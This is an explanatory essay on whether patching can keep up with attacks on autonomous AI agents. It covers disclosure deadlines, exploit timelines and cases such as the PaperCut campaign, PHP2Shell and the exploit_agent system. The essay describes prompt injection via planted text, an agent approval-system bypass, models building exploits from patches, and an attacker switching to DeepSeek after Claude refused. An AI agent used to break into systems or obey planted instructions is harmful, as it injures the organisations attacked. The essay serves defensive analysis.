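# Can patching keep pace with attacks on autonomous AI agents?

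## Agents, vulnerabilities and the steps from flaw to fix

Nearly all software contains flaws that attackers can exploit, and developers correct many of them after release. Once someone finds a flaw, the developer writes a correction, called a patch or fix, for users to install. The patch protects users who install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little or no human approval. Much of an agent is ordinary software, which its developers patch in the usual way.

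Suppose a small company has an agent that reads its email and pays its invoices. The agent's code contains a mistake, which nobody has noticed yet, that lets the sender of an invoice redirect the payment. Patching protects the company only if it gets the corrected version before a criminal sends an invoice that exploits the mistake. An intruder who broke into an ordinary email program would still have to search the mailbox for something valuable and then find a way into the bank account. The agent already has access to the mailbox and the account, and it may send the money within minutes of the email's arrival.

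The evidence on whether patching can keep pace with attacks is mixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, reports that in demonstrations models have built working attacks from published fixes within hours. It also cites the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. But in public records, the review found no noticeable shortening of the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks.

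### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model, which does the reading and deciding, and the software around it. That software comprises the program that runs the model and carries out its decisions, the tools, the connectors to outside services such as email or a bank, the memory the agent keeps between tasks, and the permissions that set what it may do. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts fit together in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in early 2026. One long-running program holds nearly everything. The model receives an instruction, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it has finished. The tools run with the full rights of the user's account. Long-term memory consists of plain text files that the program loads at every start, and another file holds unencrypted passwords and access keys.

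Developers can patch the program, the tools and the connectors like any other code. One OpenClaw flaw let a malicious web page in the user's browser connect to the agent's local control server, steal an access token and take over the agent. Another was in the approval system, which asks the user to consent to commands. When a user chose "allow always" for a command, the approval in effect covered only its outer wrapper, so an attacker could replace what was inside. Users get the fixes for flaws like these when they install the next version.

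Problems in an agent's memory and permissions need remedies other than a patch. If an attacker has slipped an instruction into a memory file, the patched program will still load that file, so someone has to remove the instruction. A stolen key keeps working until its owner revokes it. If an agent has more access than its job requires, the user usually has to reduce it.

The model is even harder to fix. It takes in the user's instructions and the text of a stranger's email as one stream, so text planted in something the agent reads can pass for an instruction. Li and colleagues class this problem, called prompt injection, as a property of the architecture, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

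### Vulnerabilities and the lists that record them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids, and an exploit is a working method or program for taking advantage of that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before a fix exists. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix available, that attackers can still exploit on any system that lacks the fix.

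A publicly disclosed vulnerability can get a number and a short entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Authorised organisations, often the software's own supplier, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). They should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and they may not refuse merely because the product is AI or runs in the cloud. Some of the rules fit agents awkwardly. An insecure default setting counts as a vulnerability, but a well-documented risky setting that the user chose does not, so the rules leave out many agents with too much freedom. Software written to do harm does not count either. Researchers found many such add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace, some built to steal passwords and keys, and the remedy is to remove them.

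Shorter lists cover known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), those with evidence of real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one and the security firm VulnCheck another. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack, and a clear action that users can take, such as installing an update. A failed attempt counts as an attack, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for vulnerable systems or a researcher's demonstration does not. An entry therefore shows that someone attempted an attack, but not how many victims there were. Because every entry needs a CVE number, a prompt injection that uses no numbered flaw in the surrounding software cannot enter CISA's list, however often it happens.

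CISA also separates patches from temporary measures, called stopgaps here, which block an attack without removing the vulnerability. The company in the example could switch off the agent's payment tool for a week, or have an employee confirm every payment to a new account number.

### Coordinated disclosure

Publishing a vulnerability as soon as it is found lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on the developer, but it also informs attackers before a fix exists. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the developer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before the details become public. Lbath and colleagues point out that this approach assumes discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

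Many people no longer believe that, and disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, had allowed 90 days for a fix and, if the fix came in time, another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team was dropping the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The AI company Anthropic, whose models find many vulnerabilities, is shortening its deadlines faster. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from 1 January 2027. Flaws already under attack keep a separate limit of seven days.

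The two policies differ on whether secrecy still helps once a fix is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details only creates a false sense of safety. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, down from 45.

Software suppliers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and push developers to fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones. Some developers might also stop trying to meet the deadline. For these reasons, the team shortened it in stages. A deadline puts pressure only on developers, and users can still leave a finished fix uninstalled for as long as they like.

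### The timeline, with an example

Eight events matter from the moment a vulnerability is introduced to the moment it causes harm. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) uses a similar list, adapted from a 2015 framework by adding the first observed attack. For an agent, it makes sense to add the moment of harm as well. The dates below are invented for an example involving the self-hosted version of the invoice agent, which each customer runs on its own computers. Customers let it pay known suppliers without asking for approval.

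| Event | Date (2026) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw introduced | 12 January | Version 3.0 recognises a known supplier by the name on the invoice and ignores the account number |
| Flaw found | 1 September | A security researcher notices the missing check |
| Flaw reported | 3 September | She writes to the developer; 90 days run until 2 December |
| Fix released | 20 October | Version 3.1 checks the account number too |
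| Flaw made public | 20 October | The developer publishes a warning and a CVE record |
| First attack | 24 October | Criminals email invoices with real suppliers' names and their own account number |
| Fix installed | differs by customer | |
| Harm done | differs by customer | The agent pays, and the criminals withdraw the money |

Company A installs version 3.1 on 22 October. Two days later the false invoice arrives and the agent rejects it. Company B updates on the first Monday of each month, so its next update is on 2 November. Its agent pays the invoice on Saturday 24 October, when nobody is in the office. For B this is an n-day attack, because it comes four days after the fix. The 2 November update closes B's exposure window, the time during which someone can attack its system through that flaw, but does not recover the money.

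If the criminals instead discover the missing check themselves and send their invoices on 28 September, the flaw is a zero-day. A's promptness doesn't protect it, and both companies pay. Only a stopgap could have helped, such as confirming new account numbers by hand, which would have stopped the payment in either version of the story. The time to exploit, counted from the release of the fix to the first attack, is now minus 22 days instead of plus 4. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn against averaging such figures, since zero-days and n-days give intervals of opposite sign. The mean here would be minus 9 days, which describes neither attack.

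If the developer is slow and version 3.1 is ready only on 15 December, the researcher still publishes on 2 December, and the flaw is public for 13 days before customers can fix it. An attack during that time still counts as a zero-day because no fix exists, even though the flaw is public. A 30-day deadline would have passed on 3 October, 17 days before the fix in the original example. Shorter deadlines make sense if developers respond by working faster and if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway.

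*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers open-source Java packages, finds that in most cases a fixed release is available by the time the official vulnerability record appears. When the release comes later, projects that depend on the package wait weeks to months for a fix they can install. Sometimes the flaw is reported publicly from the start, so attackers can read the report before a fix exists.

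Much of the timeline is hard to observe from outside. None of the attacked vulnerabilities that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined came with the date the developer learned of it. Only the organisation that runs a particular machine knows what day a fix is installed on it.

The last interval, from attack to harm, depends heavily on how the company has set up its agent. If B's agent sent payments only on Monday mornings, someone who noticed the false invoice on Sunday could still cancel the payment. Whether the attack does harm then depends on the containment time, which runs from the start of the attack until someone or something stops the agent. Once the money can't be recovered, the harm is irreversible, as it is when a secret leaks or records without a backup are deleted.

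### Hosted and self-hosted agents

A hosted agent runs on its developer's servers, so releasing a fix installs it for every customer at once. If the invoice agent had been hosted, B would have received the fix on 20 October, when A did, and the attack four days later would have failed against both. Hosting would have helped less against the attack of 28 September. The developer could have switched off payments for all customers as soon as it noticed the attack, but until then the flaw would have left them all vulnerable.

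Hosting also makes flaws harder to count. Under the CVE Program's rules, suppliers should publish a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm or if others must act on it. A less serious flaw that the developer repairs on its own servers does not have to appear in any list.

Each user of a self-hosted agent must install the fix, which may first pass through several parties. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the wait between a fix and its installation the "patch gap". Willis uses "upstream patch gap" for an earlier delay, when a component's supplier has a fix but the maker of the finished product has not yet included it. An agent built from other people's libraries and connectors is subject to both delays.

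Different parts of an agent may be updated by different parties. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, but its model may run on the servers of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The provider can replace that model overnight, but OpenClaw itself changes only when the user updates it.

### What more autonomy means

In practice, a more autonomous agent is one that takes more steps without approval, has wider permissions or runs for longer. Autonomy matters mostly after an attack has begun, because it affects how soon harm follows and how large it is. More autonomy does not by itself slow the writing or installing of a fix.

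Approval is the easiest to observe. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people tire of clicking and stop looking closely at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users let the agent run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt it more, so they still supervise it, but they step in after it has started. That is a reasonable habit for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but a poor one for payments, because the interruption may come after the transfer.

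Wider permissions let an attacker gain more. Li and colleagues single out the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to act on outside services. The invoice agent needs all three to do its job. Longer runs give an agent more chances to read hostile content while nobody is watching.

It is uncertain how far businesses have gone in this direction. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that companies' use of AI falls at weekends much as their card spending does, and concluded that employees still start and supervise most of it. The weekly pattern is decent evidence about who starts the work but weaker evidence about approval, since an agent that an employee starts can still take a hundred steps without asking.

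## How attackers build exploits from patches and hints

Anyone with both the old and new versions of a program can compare them and see what the developer fixed. In the invoice example, version 3.1 added a check of the account number on an invoice. A criminal who spots that change knows how to rob every customer still running 3.0, even if the developer announced the update as "minor improvements".

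The comparison is easiest for open-source software, including agents such as OpenClaw, because developers usually make their changes in public and often explain them in a note. Sellers of closed software such as Windows deliver only machine code, so an attacker has to translate the changed parts back into something readable. After finding the repaired code, the attacker must still work out what input reaches the flaw and how to get past the operating system's protections to turn a crash into control of the machine.

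Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, says that until recently few people could turn a patch into a working exploit, and even they needed days. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how he did it with a language model. He downloaded the code changes from a set of security patches for React, a widely used web framework, and had a working exploit half an hour later. Anand has more than ten years' experience, so his result is better evidence of how much a model can speed up an expert than of what a beginner could do.

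### Tests of a model working alone

In a June 2026 study, Anthropic researchers used an AI model instead of a human expert to try to build exploits from patches. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, patches for flaws that became public after its training data ended, so the data could not have described them.

One test used 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview, working alone, turned eight of them into exploits that could run an attacker's code. It finished the first within an hour of the patch becoming available, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. The Firefox release containing that fix was still 18 days away, so an attacker with the same model would have had over two weeks to use the exploit before ordinary users could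 install the fix.

The other test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The model had no source code and worked from the patched files, public descriptions of the flaws, and a tool that partly reconstructs code from the files. It could crash the machine through 18 of the 21 flaws and built eight complete exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first demonstration of a flaw came after 31 minutes and that the slowest complete exploit took about 5.7 hours.

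The gap between 18 crashes and eight exploits suggests that finding a flaw is now easier than exploiting it. More than half of the patches in both tests yielded no exploit, but a user thinking of postponing an update can't tell in advance whether its patch will yield one. Anthropic also points out that a real attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Windows exploits first need a foothold on the machine, which an agent could provide by obeying a planted instruction to run a command.

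### The spread to models that anyone can download

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the company's earlier models were much worse at building exploits. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes a test on one set of Firefox flaws in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In the patch study, though, Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits once the researchers had turned off the models' safeguards.

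Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. Their most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer can't close an attacker's account, and users can often train away its refusals. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models reached comparable autonomy within months, both in discovering flaws and in proving them real, which can include writing a working exploit. Their scale rates a model by the most independent work it has done on real software with mostly correct results. It doesn't measure how many targets the model fails on, so an open-weight model could match a restricted one on the scale and still succeed much less often.

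A lower success rate may be good enough for an attacker, who loses little when an attempt fails. Many flaws are also far easier to exploit than those in a browser engine. At the start of September 2026, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an attacker broke into hundreds of organisations using a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

### The PaperCut campaign

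The target was PaperCut, print-management software that many schools run on their own servers. GreyNoise, a security firm that observes attackers through decoy machines, reconstructed the campaign. PaperCut published its warning on 27 August. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, created an empty workspace and downloaded the warning and the software versions from before and after the patch. About an hour later, AI agents had compared the two versions and were developing exploits. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with the DeepSeek model instead of OpenAI's own. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate account based on recovered files, also describes the comparison of patched and unpatched versions.

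The attacker compromised the first real victim, in Australia, at 18:39, just under four hours after the start. The next morning, the attacker launched the full campaign with hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

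The well-known four-hour figure is measured from when the attacker started work. The first break-in came four days after PaperCut's warning, so an organisation that updated within three days was safe from this campaign. A monthly update schedule like Company B's would have been far too slow to protect most of the victims.

The attacker gained full control of the internal network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker did not follow up on many of the other break-ins. At some of those 12, the agents relied on two Windows flaws from 2021 that the victim had never patched. A Cloudflare filter stopped the attack on at least one target. But the agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 compromised servers, and those credentials remain exposed even after the victim installs the PaperCut fix.

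The attacker's control was also imperfect. The instructions excluded 28 countries, but the victims included nine servers in South Africa and five in Brazil, two of the excluded countries.

### An attack system that waits for patches

The PaperCut attacker lost four days by starting late. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that would remove that delay. The system, which Google's analysts call exploit_agent, is the centrepiece of their *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. It runs several AI agents that continuously compare the code of widely used programs before and after each patch. When a fix appears, the agents infer the flaw, write an exploit and launch it automatically.

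Google believes this was the first attack to run from beginning to end without a human. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The system used both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own machines, so a commercial provider could have disabled only part of it by closing their accounts.

It is less clear how well exploit_agent works. Otto gives no count of successful break-ins, and Google's analysts found that such tools leave conspicuous traces, making them easier for defenders to notice. Still, its design makes a patch's release the natural starting point for an attack, and its list could include any agent software popular enough to be worth watching.

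### PHP2Shell, where attackers struggled

The PHP2Shell case shows that some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. PHP is the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI, found two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server. The researchers agreed with PHP's developers to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready on 21 October, but the secret leaked a day early.

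Reports give different dates for the first attack because they count different things. Moses, writing for Amazon, dates the first attempt to 17 October. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, adds the hours around the release, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) supplies a log from other decoys. Together they give this order:

| October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
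|---|---|
| 12th, 21:03 | PHP's developers reserve two CVE numbers |
| 17th | Someone tries an exploit against an Amazon decoy |
| 20th | A user of the Hacker News forum leaks information about the flaws |
| 21st, about 02:00 | More exploits begin to reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21st, 08:36 | GreyNoise's decoys record their first related activity |
| 21st, about 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fixes and details |
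| 26th | CISA adds both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities |
| 28th, 05:14 | An attack succeeds against a GreyNoise decoy for the first time |

The time to exploit is therefore minus four days if measured to the first attempt, and almost seven days if measured to a success against GreyNoise's decoys. CISA lists flaws even when attempts to exploit them have failed, so it could add these flaws two days before that success. The attempt on 17 October came three days before the forum leak, so the leak can't explain it. Either someone else had found the flaws or the information had already leaked some other way. Amazon's researchers could not tell how the attacker got it.

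Attempts multiplied once the fixes were out. Cloudflare counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. Most were useless. Two days after the release, Greig (2026) asked dozens of experts for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, and none knew of a successful attack. The usual obstacle was a standard protection that puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit written for one machine fails on another. The security firm VulnCheck found a way around it, but its director of exploit development called the work "far from trivial".

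The difficulty gave defenders about a week. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Some defenders could not have used that time, because PHP's developers released official fixes only for version 8.2 and later. One day after the release, the scanning firm Censys still counted more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on fixed ones.

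The PaperCut attacker had working attacks within hours of downloading the patch, while most PHP2Shell attackers were still failing two days after the fixes came out. Developers of agent software can't count on attackers struggling as much as the PHP2Shell attackers did. Many flaws in agents are missing checks, like the one in the invoice example, and an attacker can exploit a missing check without guessing where anything sits in memory.

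### When a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, found that an attacker may not even need the patch to build an exploit. His example was a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. The flaw let a visitor request files outside the folder the website was supposed to share. On a machine that also runs an agent, those files might include the agent's stored passwords and keys.

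According to the official timeline, republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL (2026), a researcher reported the flaw privately on 11 August 2026. The maintainers posted a proposed fix for public discussion on 14 August and released the corrected version on 20 August. This was quick for volunteer-run software. But Willison (2026) recounts that within about ten minutes of the proposal going public, Madhavapeddy's own website began receiving requests of the kind that would exploit the flaw.

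Those requests suggest that someone had read the proposal, but they don't prove it. Path traversal is an old and common weakness, and automated scanners constantly test web servers for it. In *Path-based attacks against web servers*, Bassill describes finding very similar requests in the logs of an ordinary server. Some of the traffic that Madhavapeddy saw may have been routine scanning that happened to arrive while he was paying attention.

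His own experiment, which tested whether an AI agent could find the exploit without seeing the fix, is better evidence. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the request under its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro then wrote the exploit in under a minute from a vague description. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch, "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

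A hint helps so much because it shrinks the search. An attacker's agent can look for a known kind of mistake in a known place and test each guess by running it, rather than look for every kind of mistake in every file without knowing whether there is anything to find. Madhavapeddy knew that the flaw was real, but anyone who overhears that a certain library has a file-access problem knows nearly as much.

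Defenders can act on a rumour too. After the PHP leak, French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the fix. A company that hears of a flaw in its agent can switch the agent off if the business can do without it for a few days.

### Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready

Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, an agreement among those who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a fix is ready. The more suppliers need the fix, the more people have to keep the secret. jericho (2026) argues in *vulnerability embargos are dead* that a flaw in the Linux kernel affects too many suppliers for a fully coordinated release to be possible.

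One example is Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw from spring 2026. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, had agreed on a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions. The embargo broke within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how the secret got out. According to The Decoder, other people had independently discovered and published the same class of flaw. jefftk (2026) instead explains in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that Linux developers often fix a flaw openly in the code and tell only a closed group that it has security implications. Someone noticed Kim's change, understood what it meant and said so in public. Developing the patch privately would have prevented the second kind of leak but not the first.

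Shorter embargoes are the most popular reply, and Project Zero and Anthropic have both adopted them. How much they help depends on how often other people find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery within a period of *t* days is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(*t*/365),

which comes to about 1.4% for a 90-day embargo and 0.5% for a 30-day one. With so little to gain, giving developers the extra 60 days makes sense.

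Anand, by contrast, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. At that rate, about eight people would report it in 30 days and two in a week, so cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 still leaves plenty of time for a dishonest finder. These are extreme cases, since people who hoard zero-days probably choose obscure ones and free shopping is easy to notice. The shorter deadlines should help most with flaws in between, which somebody else is likely to find in two or three months but not in two or three weeks.

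Some open-source developers would drop the embargo for flaws found with AI. In an April 2026 discussion quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026), Jacob Bachmeyer argued that a model will give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question, so such flaws "should be considered already publicly known". Tarreau replied that he increasingly treats them that way. Dropping the embargo is reasonable when the flaw took one simple request to find, but it is riskier when the search took weeks of computing or unusual skill, because publication then reveals a flaw that attackers might not have found for a long time.

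Developers could also release every security fix as soon as its code becomes public, instead of saving it for the next scheduled version. This would have removed the six-day gap for cohttp and the 18-day gap for Firefox. It would not have helped the PaperCut victims, who already had a fix available. It also leaves less time for testing, and a bad update can break an agent that a business relies on. The developer of a hosted agent can install a fix on its own servers before anyone outside sees the changed code, whereas customers of a self-hosted agent receive the fix when attackers do.

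Developers can also release a fix without explaining it. This deprives attackers of a hint, and the cohttp experiment showed that hints are valuable. But exploit_agent starts from the code changes, so a missing explanation would probably slow it only a little. Withholding the explanation can also delay users' updates. Company B, which updates once a month, would update early if warned that strangers can redirect its payments, but would be much less likely to do so for an update described only as "minor improvements".

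## How soon flaws are attacked after they become public

The PaperCut and PHP2Shell cases show how quickly attackers can move after a patch, but not how long users usually have to install one. To measure that, security firms take a large set of exploited flaws and count the days from each flaw's patch or CVE record to the first sign of an attack. Their published figures for 2025 include minus seven days, five days and 120 days. The figures differ because the firms count between different events, choose different flaws and average the results differently.

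### Mandiant's falling average

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put the average time to exploit at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, according to Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*. The average fell to 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and to five for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. A later Help Net Security article, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, gives minus one day for 2024 and an estimated minus seven for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the last figure to mean that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists.

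Mandiant counts days from the developer's release of the patch, so an attack on a zero-day counts as a negative number. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) counted the days from the patch to the first reported attack for 60 flaws from 2018 and most of 2019. Attackers had exploited 58% of them before the patch came out, so attacks before the patch were already routine in 2019, when Mandiant's average was 63 days after the patch.

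A few very old flaws can produce a positive average like that. Metrick and colleagues mention two with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 whose first known attacks came in 2019. If the patches came out in about the same years as the CVE numbers, the gaps between patch and attack for these two flaws total about 16 years, or 5,840 days. Spread over 60 flaws, that adds 97 days to the average. If Mandiant's 63-day average includes these two flaws, the average for the other 58 was below zero.

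Mandiant chose its later samples differently, using 246 flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022 for one analysis and 138 disclosed in 2023 for the next. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) announced the second analysis in October 2024, so no flaw disclosed in 2023 could have waited two years for its first attack. Part of the fall from 63 days to five therefore probably comes from how Mandiant chose the flaws.

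*Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, on the technology site prog.world, reports that Mandiant excluded 15 flaws with unusually long gaps from its five-day average, and that including them would have raised the average to 47 days. That is longer than the 32 days reported for the two years before.

The share of zero-days among exploited flaws is a steadier measure. It rose from 58% in the 2018–19 sample to 62% for 2021–22 and 70% for 2023, when 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days. Attackers seem to be striking before the patch more often, but the change is much less dramatic than a drop from two months to below zero.

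AI can't explain most of the drop either. Lbath and colleagues point out that the average had already reached five days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI.

The statistics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also come from an unusual set of attacks, the targeted intrusions that the firm itself investigated. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in those cases in 2025 were all zero-days. Spies and well-funded criminals can afford zero-days, and they choose specific victims. A small company with an invoice agent is more likely to be attacked by people who scan the whole internet for a known flaw.

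The first attack anywhere in the world may come long before the first attack that threatens such a company. Metrick and colleagues describe a flaw in Adobe Flash that North Korean hackers were using in September 2017, months before its disclosure. A Russian group used it within eight days of the disclosure, and financially motivated attackers within about a month. The gap is negative in Mandiant's data, but a firm of no interest to North Korea still had time to install the fix.

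### Five invented flaws

A small example shows how much the result depends on the method. Suppose researchers study five flaws in agent software, all with patches.

| Where the flaw is | Days from patch to first attack |
|---|---|
| Browser tool | −180 |
| Invoice reader | +3 |
| Calendar connector | +21 |
| Memory store | +45 |
| Approval screen | +76 |

The mean of the five numbers is minus seven days, the same as Mandiant's figure for 2025, but the median is plus 21 days. Attackers exploited four of the flaws only after the patch. The mean is negative only because someone had been quietly exploiting the fifth, in the browser tool, for six months before its patch.

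The mean also depends on how far back investigators can trace that first attack. If the victims' logs covered only the last 30 days before the patch, the entry for the browser tool would be minus 30. The mean would then be plus 23 days, while the median would stay at 21. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, but organizations usually keep logs for only 90, so some first attacks must be older than the dates on record.

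Leaving out zero-days, as a study of n-days would, raises the mean from minus seven days to 36 and the median from 21 to 33. A late discovery can raise the mean much more. Adding a sixth flaw, patched five years before its first known attack, to the original five raises the mean to 298 days but the median only to 33.

Measuring the time to attack from the CVE record instead of the patch can even turn a positive delay into a negative one. Suppose the developer fixed the invoice reader and published the record five days later. The attack three days after the patch would then come two days before the record, so a study that counts from records would class it as a zero-day, even though a user who installed the patch promptly was safe.

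To choose an update schedule, a company needs to know what share of attacks would arrive before the update, rather than the mean or median time to attack. If it updated instantly, it would still be open to one of the five attacks, the one on the browser tool. If it took a week, it would be open to two, and if it took 30 days, to three. Shortening the delay from 30 days to a week would therefore avoid one of the five attacks.

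### VulnCheck's count from the public record

VulnCheck publishes enough detail to do the same with real data. It measures time from when the CVE record appears, and its list is much longer than CISA's. In 2025 it added 884 flaws with first evidence of attacks, compared with 245 on CISA's list, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers another 495 from January to June 2026.

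The share attacked on or before the day of the record fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. It was 23.6% in 2024, so 2025 looks more like an exception than part of a trend. The median time from the record to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck interprets this as attackers getting faster, but the full distribution suggests another explanation.

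| First evidence of an attack, counted from the CVE record | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the record | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years after | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years after | 13% | 11% |

The first two rows together make up 38% of the list in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the share of flaws attacked within the first month barely changed. The biggest change was in flaws more than two years old, which fell from 26% of the list to 19%, lowering the median age.

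A change in how VulnCheck collects data may have contributed to this. In 2025 it began taking reports from CrowdSec, a network that gathers sightings of attacks from its users. A new source can add many old flaws at once if it includes attacks on them that nobody had reported before.

The types of product on the list also affect the timing figures. Makers of operating systems often announce a patch and an attack together, so their flaws tend to fall in the top row. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, grew from 18% of the list in 2025 to a third in early 2026, largely because of WordPress plugins. This change in the mix could cause a drop in same-day attacks even if no attacker slowed down.

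VulnCheck's figures can still give a rough idea of how much faster patching helps. About 61% of the flaws on the 2026 list had no known attack until more than a month after the CVE record was published. If the patch came out with the record, Company B's monthly updates would have been in time for nearly all of those. For 23%, even Company A's two-day schedule would usually have been too slow. For the 15% in between, updating within days instead of within a month can mean installing the patch before the first known attack rather than after it.

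But the list gives equal weight to a flaw that attackers use against thousands of companies in its first week and an obscure one that somebody tries against a decoy four years later. The 15% could therefore account for a much larger share of the actual break-ins.

### CISA's list

Lbath and colleagues used CISA's shorter list and measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to the day CISA added the flaw. For flaws added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA added 24% to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record. Neither figure shows a trend over those years.

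The 90-day limit accounts for much of the gap between these few days and VulnCheck's 80. It excludes every flaw first attacked later, and about 30% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list had no known attack until more than a year after the record appeared. The limit also makes comparisons between years fairer. A flaw from 2022 has had four years in which it could be attacked, while one from early 2026 has had only months, so without a common limit, attacks on recent flaws would appear to come sooner.

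Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) uses much the same list but reaches a more alarming conclusion, that the time for predicting which flaws attackers will choose has "collapsed". The security firm found that between 2024 and 2025 the median time from publication to CISA's listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. But a mean of 61 days with a median of 8.5 is possible only if some flaws took far longer than 90 days, so Rapid7's sample includes late cases that Lbath and colleagues set aside. A few such cases can account for a halved mean, as the sixth invented flaw showed, and the median's fall of three and a half days is small.

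A listing date is also later than the attack that led to it. CISA added the PHP2Shell flaws nine days after the first recorded attempt to exploit them. CISA's dates are therefore better for comparing years than for estimating how long defenders have to patch.

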